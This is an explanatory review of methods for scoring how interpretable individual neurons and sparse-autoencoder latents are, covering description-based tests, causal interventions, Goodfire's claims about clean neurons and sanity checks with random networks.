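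Drawing the whole test set at random would be even worse, because there would be a two-in-three chance that none of the 40 texts activated the neuron. Any description of something rare would then look perfect.

Paulo and colleagues also devised a test called fuzzing, in which the judge sees texts with some words marked and decides whether those words are the ones that activate the unit. In the version that Zhang and Wang describe, 50 of the 70 texts have correct marks, so a judge that always answers "correct" would have an accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

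Fuzzing exposes descriptions that fit the general topic of a text but not the specific words that activate the unit, though it misses descriptions that are too broad. Zhang and Wang discuss a unit that responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop" but has the description "stop". Every text in a fuzzing test activates the unit, so "stop" picks out the right word each time. A text such as "stop the car" would reveal the mistake, but it isn't in the test because it doesn't activate the unit.

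### Writing new text that should activate the neuron

If a description is accurate, someone who knows nothing else about the neuron should be able to write text that activates it. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, call this property clarity. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the researcher pairs each of them with random natural texts. If P is the share of pairs in which the new text has the higher activation, then

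clarity = |2P − 1|

Clarity is 0 if the new texts activate the neuron more than random texts in half of the pairs, 0.8 if they do so in 90% of the pairs, and 1 if they always do. Clarity is an absolute value, so it is also 0.8 if the new texts activate the neuron less in 90% of the pairs. A neuron that represents a concept through low activations can therefore also score highly.

Some plausible descriptions fail this test completely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent that the public database Neuronpedia describes as responding to web development instructions. Texts written from that description did not activate the latent, which actually responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another latent, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

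Clarity does not measure whether other kinds of text activate the neuron. "Mentions of Socrates" would have a clarity of 1 for the neuron above, since new texts about Socrates would all activate it. FADE therefore includes two measures based on natural text. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the described concept, and the researcher discards the texts rated 1. One of the measures, responsiveness, is the clarity formula applied to the texts rated 2 and those rated 0.

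Purity is the average precision of the same ratings. The researcher sorts the texts from highest to lowest activation and, at each text rated 2, calculates what share of the texts so far are rated 2. Purity is the average of these shares. If the top three texts are rated 2, 0 and 2 and no other text is rated 2, purity is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

Purity falls when unrelated texts activate the neuron as strongly as the described ones. But it depends only on how the texts rank by activation, and in the Socrates example every text about Socrates ranks above every text about Los Angeles. Purity, clarity and responsiveness would all be 1. All three can miss a second meaning that is consistently weaker than the first.

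Discarding the 1s also makes the test easier. When Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, it gave 24,766 texts a 1 and 19,716 a 2, so discarding the 1s removes more than half of the texts that have any connection with the description. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also discards the 1s.

These measures still reveal problems that simulating activations does not. Puri and colleagues tested Transluce's descriptions of 1,000 neurons from one layer and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score were only slightly better than the rest of the sample in clarity and responsiveness, and were worse in purity.

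The measures also disagree about whether neurons or SAE latents are easier to describe. The results below are for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Units | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
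| SAE, 65,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

When the same method writes the descriptions, latents in both SAEs score higher than neurons on purity, and those in the smaller SAE also score higher on responsiveness, but neurons score higher on clarity. Puri and colleagues suggest that latents respond to narrower concepts, which need more precise descriptions. By contrast, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, found that latents were significantly more interpretable than neurons on average. It used Claude 3 Opus to describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and to predict their activations on new text.

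FADE's fourth measure tests the neuron's causal role by changing its activation and checking whether the described concept then appears more in the text the network generates.

### Choosing the describer and the judge

The choice of describer can matter more than the choice of unit. In the table above, replacing Neuronpedia's descriptions of the smaller SAE raises clarity by 0.14, more than the difference between neurons and latents. When Puri and colleagues replaced a very small describer, Llama-3.2-1B, with GPT-4o, clarity rose from 0.39 to 0.61 and purity from 0.35 to 0.73. Later work has used stronger models to write descriptions. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, for example, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) used GPT-5.2 and scored its descriptions on clarity, responsiveness and purity.

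Two groups that used different scores and different units reached different conclusions about how to prompt the describer. Choi and colleagues found that one worked example in the prompt gave better descriptions than several, and that highlighting the activating words worked better than listing activations as numbers. Puri and colleagues found steady gains up to 20 examples and a slight advantage for numbers. The groups could both be right, but a describer tuned for one test may not be the best for another.

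Judges disagree most about borderline texts. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and on 79% of those it rated 2, but on only 45% of those it rated 1. If a researcher includes near misses to make the test harder, the score will therefore depend more on which judge is used.

### Atomic interpretable units

The description "Socrates or Los Angeles" gets a perfect score in the detection example, although the neuron has two unrelated meanings. Zhang and Wang conclude that description tests measure whether a unit's meanings can be put into words, not whether it has only one. They also argue that monosemanticity is too narrow a goal for an SAE, because a set of individually clear latents can still contain duplicates or leave concepts out.

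Their alternative is a basis of atomic interpretable units, meaning a set of units that people can use directly in an explanation without breaking them down further. For a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, they require five properties:

- **Non-redundancy:** no two units represent the same concept.
- **Completeness:** every concept has a unit.
- **Monosemanticity:** no unit represents more than one concept.
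- **No dead units:** every unit is active on some inputs.
- **Sparsity:** few units are active on any one input.

The first four properties amount to a one-to-one match between concepts and units. An SAE with fewer latents than there are concepts must combine or omit some concepts, and an SAE with more must have some unused or duplicate latents. Sparsity is needed because nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term is clear.

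Reconstruction error indirectly measures completeness, and simple counts are enough to measure dead units and sparsity. To measure monosemanticity, Zhang and Wang designed a description test called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME).

### How DAME works

A latent's dominance is its average share of the total activation. Zhang and Wang sort the latents of an SAE by dominance and sample 20 from each quarter, so that the few latents that contribute most are well represented. They give Mistral-7B the 20 texts that activate a latent most strongly, without the activation values, and instruct it to describe the latent in at most 15 words.

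The remaining texts supply three groups with high, medium and low activations. The judge, also Mistral-7B, receives the description and one text from each group, with the most strongly activating word marked, and ranks the three texts by activation. The latent's score is the share of 20 such questions in which the judge ranks all three texts correctly.

The framework then compares this score with an uninformed baseline:

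lift = average score with the description − average score without information

Three texts have six possible orders, so random guessing is right 17% of the time. A latent with 62% accuracy has a lift of about 45 percentage points. Zhang and Wang's main results are accuracies without the 17% subtracted.

The baseline may be too low. In the published procedure, the strongest text is always example A, the middle one B and the weakest C. Unless the code shuffles them, a judge that tends to rank texts in the order given would score well with any description. Measuring the judge's accuracy with an unrelated description would show whether this happens.

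Ranking makes the test sensitive to differences in activation strength that a yes-or-no question ignores. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features and wrote two descriptions of each, one correct and one with the high and medium cases swapped. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting activations in discrete steps did so for 67, and the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. The comparison favours DAME because it was built to detect this kind of error.

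However, a neuron can have a high DAME score without having a single meaning. In the Socrates example, 80 activating texts remain after the describer uses 20. The 20 strongest all mention Socrates, the 20 weakest all mention Los Angeles, and the middle group of 20 has ten of each. Given the description "mentions of Socrates", the judge can put Socrates ahead of Los Angeles but has to guess the order of the two texts that mention the same thing, so its accuracy is 50%.

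If the neuron fired only on Socrates, all three texts would fit the description equally well. Accuracy would fall to 17%, or to 50% if the weakest texts did not activate the neuron at all. This neuron, which has one meaning, would score no higher than the neuron with two meanings, and possibly lower. Zhang and Wang accept that DAME does not count a latent's concepts, and they call it evidence relevant to monosemanticity rather than proof of it.

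### Hidden polysemanticity

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents had an average accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. Zhang and Wang call the problem hidden because conventional tests can miss it. In two SAEs, the gaps were 12 and 10 points under DAME but almost zero under a yes-or-no test on the same latents.

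The overall gap of 2.3 points is small, but it remains in several checks. The gap is 2 points when dominant latents are compared with others that fire about equally often. Allowing longer descriptions, up to 60 words, does not help the dominant latents more than the others. Zhang and Wang also varied the describer and the judge on six SAEs. The table gives the accuracy of the most dominant quarter minus that of the rest, in percentage points.

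| Describer | Mistral-7B as judge | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −11.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.3 | −18.8 |

The gap is always negative, but its size varies almost sixfold. It is also much larger for these SAEs than for the benchmark as a whole, so the table is better evidence that the gap is negative than of its typical size.

DAME does not count meanings, so the evidence for polysemanticity comes largely from synthetic data with 128 known concepts. In 71 of 105 SAEs trained on these data, dominant latents were significantly less specific to one concept, meaning that there was a smaller gap between their correlations with the best-matching and second-best concepts. Their activations also correlated more strongly with "either of two concepts" (0.62) than with any single concept (0.45).

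The pattern is less consistent in larger language models. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The Qwen3 percentages are no higher than expected if dominance made no difference.

### Redundancy

Like MS, description tests don't detect duplicate latents. Zhang and Wang look for duplicates by comparing the directions dᵢ that latents add to the reconstruction, and count two latents as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter have 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

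Some redundant latents fire in different contexts, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times together. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the residual stream made the network more likely to continue certain prompts with "aim". Each latent's description could be accurate and score highly, but an explanation that named only one latent would link their shared effect to only one grammatical context.

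It is unclear how common sharding is. About a fifth of the latent pairs with similar directions fire in largely separate places, but so do most pairs with dissimilar directions. GPT-5.6 Sol examined the texts for the candidate pairs and consistently found two varieties of one broader concept in 16% of the pairs. For 51% of the pairs, there was too little evidence to judge.

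## Scoring a neuron by what it does in the network

In the toy layer, neuron C scored best on every input-based measure, although the rest of the network never uses its output. To account for this, a researcher can measure a neuron's effect, either by changing its activation and recording how the network's output changes, or by working out what its contribution to the residual stream does in later layers. Setting neuron C to 0 doesn't change the network's output, so it has no causal role to score.

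Neuron A also looks different when scored by its effect, as single rather than mixed. It fires on cats and cars, but setting it to 0 changes the network's output only on cats, from 1 to 0. On cars the output was already 0, because the output unit needs A and B to fire together and B does not fire on cars.

### Why inputs and effects can disagree

A neuron in a transformer can fire for many reasons, but it always adds the same output vector, w, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the word "John" to two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does the same thing in both cases, but texts about hacking and texts about the Bible have little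 in common, so a similarity score would probably rate it as mixed. The automated description of its activating texts, made with the method of Choi and colleagues, does not mention John.

Whether this neuron has one meaning depends on what a researcher wants to know. They can treat it as a "John" neuron to tell which word the model is about to produce, but they can't rely on it to tell whether the model is processing a request about hacking.

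The sign of the activation matters too. In many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here h is the input to the layer, g and u are two separate lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers no lower than about −0.28. The first factor acts as a gate, which is open when g·h is positive. There are four possible combinations of signs:

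| Gate input g·h | Second factor u·h | Activation | The neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, can be large | w |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, can be large | −w |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, usually small | −w |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, usually small | w |

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting all four sign combinations of a neuron's gate and input activations, because some combinations have quite different functions in the same neuron. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles, and many score each pole separately. The "John" neuron has only negative activations when its gate is open, so the vector that promotes "John" is −w, where w is the neuron's output weight vector.

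### Replacing a neuron's activation with a prediction

An explanation of a neuron implies that some inputs are interchangeable. If neuron A responded to cats and nothing else, its activation on one image without a cat could replace its activation on any other. A researcher can make such swaps, run the network and measure the damage. Comparing this with the damage from completely random swaps gives a score:

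recovered share = 1 − D(explanation) / D(random)

where D is the change in the network's output. The score is 1 if swaps that respect the explanation do no damage, and 0 if they do as much damage as random ones. For neuron A, let D be the share of images on which the output becomes wrong.

| Swaps of A's activation | Wrong outputs | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Between any two images | 25% | 0 |
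| Only among cats, or only among other images | 8.3% | 0.67 |
| Only among cats and cars, or only among other images | 0% | 1 |

The explanation "cats" fails on images of dogs. A swap can give a dog image the activation that A had on a car, and because B also fires on dogs, the network then outputs "cat". The explanation therefore has to cover A's response to cars, even though setting A to 0 on cars has no effect. "Cats or cars" gets the perfect score, so this test, like the description tests, measures whether an explanation is right, not how many meanings a neuron has. For neuron C, both kinds of damage are zero, so the score is undefined. A report should therefore give the damage from random swaps alongside the recovered share.

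Huang, in *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, applied an early form of this test to GPT-2 small. To find neurons that respond to prepositions, Huang correlated each neuron's activations with those of an ideal neuron that outputs 1 on every preposition and 0 on every other word. For the ten neurons with the highest correlation, Huang ran 10,000 text samples of nine tokens each. At every position, Huang replaced the neuron's activation with its activation from another text, chosen at random on the condition that the tokens in both texts were prepositions or neither was.

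Huang first measured damage by the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The results were erratic, and for two neurons random swaps even lowered the loss. A disturbance can push the probability of one particular token up or down, so a change in loss is a poor guide to how much a neuron matters. Huang then switched to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

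KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

where P(t) is the original probability of token t, Q(t) is its probability after the swap, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. KL is 0 if the model's predictions stay exactly the same and positive otherwise. By this measure, swaps that respected the explanation did less damage than random ones for all ten neurons. The recovered share was highest for the three neurons that best matched the imaginary preposition neuron.

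Ten neurons are too few to establish a trend. There is also no proof that a recovered share of 60% would mean that 60% of what a neuron conveys is about prepositions. The software couldn't scrub several neurons together, so if the ten preposition neurons back one another up, each could look unimportant on its own even though the model depends on them as a group.

### Goodfire's essay on clean neurons

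Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, makes the broadest case so far for studying neurons directly. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which popularised the cat-and-car neuron, and OpenAI's study of GPT-2's neurons. He argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition.

The essay's best-known figure is Cammarata's estimate, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of the poles do a single main job. Many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

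He adds that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The percentages also depend on whether closely related things, such as similar idioms in two languages, count as one. In small samples that he examined more closely, using only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were something other than an arbitrary mixture. He considers any single cleanliness score a rough guide.

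The Titanic neuron also shows how a tool can make a neuron seem more polysemantic than it is. An automated analysis that used only the preceding text had assigned the neuron unrelated functions, but in many of those texts it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear.

Cammarata contrasts his 90% estimate with two results from 2023. In one, a rater gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by OpenAI's most generous measure. The model, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

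Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops related offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find no connection. Superposition would instead combine features because they seldom occur together, whether or not they are related. If Cammarata is right, researchers can work out why a neuron responds to several things by tracing how it developed. But his 90% then includes neurons whose inputs form a chain of associations, which would score poorly on a test of whether the inputs resemble one another.

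### The vision examples again

The essay also reinterprets the two classic examples from InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This explanation can be tested in the same way as the older suggestion that the neuron responds to sleekness. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should also fire on Vs that belong to neither cats nor cars.

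His second reinterpretation concerns the car feature that appeared to spread into several dog neurons. If this were superposition, some later neuron should combine those dog neurons to recover the car feature. Cammarata reports that none does, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This undermines the example, but it doesn't show that superposition never occurs in such networks.

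New training runs provide more direct evidence about whether a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity. Cammarata could easily interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented coarser categories, such as one car neuron in place of several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things instead.

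However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite for AlexNet, an older image classifier. Its neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. AlexNet could have defects like those Cammarata found in the original InceptionV1, which would explain the difference. In that case, how well neurons work as units depends on the architecture, so a finding about one network may not apply to another.

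### Sparsity, modes and simulated neurons

Goodfire published its technical results in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test three reasons neurons might be unsuitable as units of analysis. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, their strongest activations might be too varied for any short description, or descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neurons fire.

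This is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Each time the model ran, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in that run to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

Percentages of loss can make damage look small because part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. If a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058 and increases the avoidable part by 19%. In a discussion of SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) argued that researchers should convert a rise in loss into the training compute that would produce an equally good model. An average can also hide the fact that a model has lost particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning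 with double-negative activations, which are usually small.

The experiment shows that most expert neurons contribute little to any one prediction, but not that each of the others has a single meaning. A layer could have few active neurons that each serve several purposes. Arora and colleagues had already used the sparsity of neurons to trace neuron circuits.

To find out what a neuron's strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced the subcircuit for each one, which consists of the earlier components that drive the neuron and the later ones that use its output. They then grouped activations with similar subcircuits into modes. Activations on texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron interacts with the same components in both. Most neurons have either a single mode or one with a much larger causal effect than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also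 has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Of the measures so far, modes come closest to the criterion that a unit should play a single causal role. They still depend on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as the same, much as input-based scores depend on how finely the labels divide concepts. The analysis concentrates on activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, where Tigges and colleagues find the neuron has most of its influence. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

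AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons after running experiments on them. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison passages were random texts, which rarely reveal that a description is too broad, as the Socrates example showed. Writers working from the descriptions also produced text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is an impressive test of whether the described pattern is real, though it would not reveal a second meaning that activates the neuron less strongly.

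Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions. In the most demanding test, Tigges and colleagues put back activations simulated token by token from the neuron's description, which reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. If switching off the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible restoration removed 0.008 of that increase, the simulation would remove about 0.006. The result applies only where the neuron is strongly active, but unlike a correlation between predicted and actual activations, the test gives more weight to errors that do more harm to the model's predictions.

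The 73% figure comes from replacing one neuron at a time with a simulation. If thousands of neurons were simulated together, their errors could cancel out, or later layers could amplify them. Bushnaq raised the same concern about SAEs, which degrade a model when inserted at a single layer and may do more harm at several. Testing whether the descriptions jointly explain the model would require replacing many neurons at once.

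### Reading the vector that a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, at the AI company Anthropic, studied neurons through their outputs. They addressed three common objections: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and single facts are spread over many neurons.

They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the model later on. The J-lens averages this matrix over many positions in many texts. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it gives a list of words that the neuron tends to promote.

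Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with earlier findings that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can do so and still contribute one concept, as the "John" neuron does.

The figure also measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, because Shone and Dunlap counted occasions on which a neuron acts, while Cammarata counted neuron poles and considered everything that makes them fire. The methods can give different results for the same neuron. For example, if different earlier neurons activate the "John" neuron for the password tool and for the Gospel, Goodfire's method might assign the two facts to separate modes, while the J-lens would give the same word for both.

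Shone and Dunlap tested the other objections by intervening on the model. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also switched neurons off to make the model get facts wrong. This usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The second result shows that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. It does not show how the neurons' contributions combine, or whether the concepts would be enough to predict the model's answer.

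Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the J-lens's average. They developed an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. But even the improved lens has one fixed matrix for each layer, so it describes a vector's average effect, which could differ from its effect in a particular context.

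In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained vectors that steer a language model, meaning that they change its behaviour when added to its activations. One vector steered the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A correct reading of each vector separately can therefore fail to predict what the vectors do together. This matters for neurons because an MLP layer always adds the contributions of many of them. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments do not show that ordinary neurons do the same.

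Another way to measure a neuron's effect is to change its activation directly. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed the activation of each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B once up and once down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up.

The pushes could be up to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream vector, so these replies may be weak evidence of what the neurons do at ordinary strength. The library's creators also warn that a neuron may act differently on other prompts. The same researchers report more practical tests, such as detecting harmful text, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026).

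### Sparsity across 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within that limit. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP layer.

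In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families show smaller increases:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
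|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had one meaning and a perfect description, a list of them would be too long for anyone to read as an explanation of a prediction. An explanation of one narrow behaviour may need far fewer neurons, since the loss covers everything that goes into predicting the next token. Still, the trend suggests that the problem of combinations gets harder in larger models, even though each neuron is active on a smaller share of tokens.

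The group also recalculated the result for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose at each layer, and left intact a shared expert that processes every token. When the count includes the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%. The model is still sparser than the dense ones, but the difference is smaller than it was with the 7.8% figure.

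Routing can also make a neuron look more selective. The strongest activations of expert neurons fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. If a router sent only pictures of animals to the toy layer, neuron A would never receive a picture of a car and would look like a pure cat detector. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into clusters. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups.

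This selectivity still matters, because the router is part of the model and the neuron processes only those tokens. But it comes from the router and the neuron together, and a measurement of expert neurons may not apply to a dense model. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives. The replication tests only sparsity, and the group plans a separate labelling study of Cammarata's 90%.

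### Unfamiliar prompts and the wider criticism

A neuron's effects, like its activations, depend on the texts used in the test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that it is crucial to know which documents Goodfire used, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens that cause erratic behaviour, system prompts, and malicious prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. As a simple baseline, it suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

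None of the recovery scores above includes that baseline. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" might simulate a neuron well but reveal nothing about the model beyond what is obvious from the text. Rare modes are another reason to test unusual prompts, since a mode that seldom appears in ordinary text could matter in another setting.

Some established researchers doubted the essay's larger conclusions. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts spoke in October, before Goodfire published its technical paper. The measurements in that paper partly address his first criticism, but they do less to address the second because they concern individual neurons.

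Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone could identify 90% of a network's parts without being able to explain how they work together, and most of what a network does may lie in those interactions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the field's overall position. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

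### The theoretical case against superposition in neurons

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why neurons might be easier to interpret than other parts of a network. Linsefors expects a well-trained transformer with little spare capacity to use superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

The first reason is that if the residual stream already contains noise from interference between features that share directions, superposition in the neurons would add more. The second is that the residual stream has a greater need for compression. In Qwen3-8B, for example, all 442,368 neurons in 36 layers write to the same stream, which has only a few thousand dimensions, while each layer has 12,288 neurons.

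Linsefors's third reason is that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, since using neurons to remove noise would leave fewer for other work. The fourth is that VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a network's weights into simpler components, finds fewer active components than neurons in MLP layers. If those layers stored more features than neurons, one might expect more active components than neurons. That evidence depends on VPD finding all the components, and the first three reasons concern trade-offs that could differ between networks.

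Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic. They start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that vary with context. Even if Linsefors is right, the absence of superposition would not make every neuron monosemantic, as neurons A and B in the toy layer show.

Linsefors's argument also leaves superposition in the residual stream, through which neurons in different layers communicate. Multiplying one unit's output vector by another's input weights gives the strength of the connection between them, but because so many units share the stream, some connections are large only by accident. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights, and define them as connections between interpretable parts that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two units can have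 a strong connection in the weights and never be active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Even if researchers knew what every neuron means, they would therefore still have to find out which connections the model uses before they could read its circuits from the weights.

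## Checking that a single-neuron score can be trusted

A neuron can score well because of something the network learned, or because of the test data, the judge or the formula. An evaluator can rule out many of these other causes with little work by running the same scoring code on something that should score badly. Checking whether a score is related to a neuron's importance or usefulness takes more work, because it requires interventions on the network and sometimes new training runs.

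### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its units should score much worse than those of a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this for SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of each model and of several altered copies:

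- a copy with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token, and the final matrix that produces its predictions
- the model as it was before training
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

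Llama-3.1-70B described 100 random latents from each SAE and was the judge in the fuzzing test. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one (0.5 for guessing).

In the largest model, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained one, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, latents from the random networks scored lower, so the check is harder to pass in larger models, which matter more. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations showed a similar overlap between random and trained networks.

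A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and a latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe. The control removes this consistency, which is why its scores collapse. To see how far latents depended on single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. High entropy is no virtue by itself, because the control had high entropy throughout. A convincing latent needs both a good description and more entropy than latents from a random network.

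The result concerns average scores, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The result may also depend on the data. They point to earlier work on chess-playing transformers, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Individual words are rare and meaningful before any network processes them, but a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

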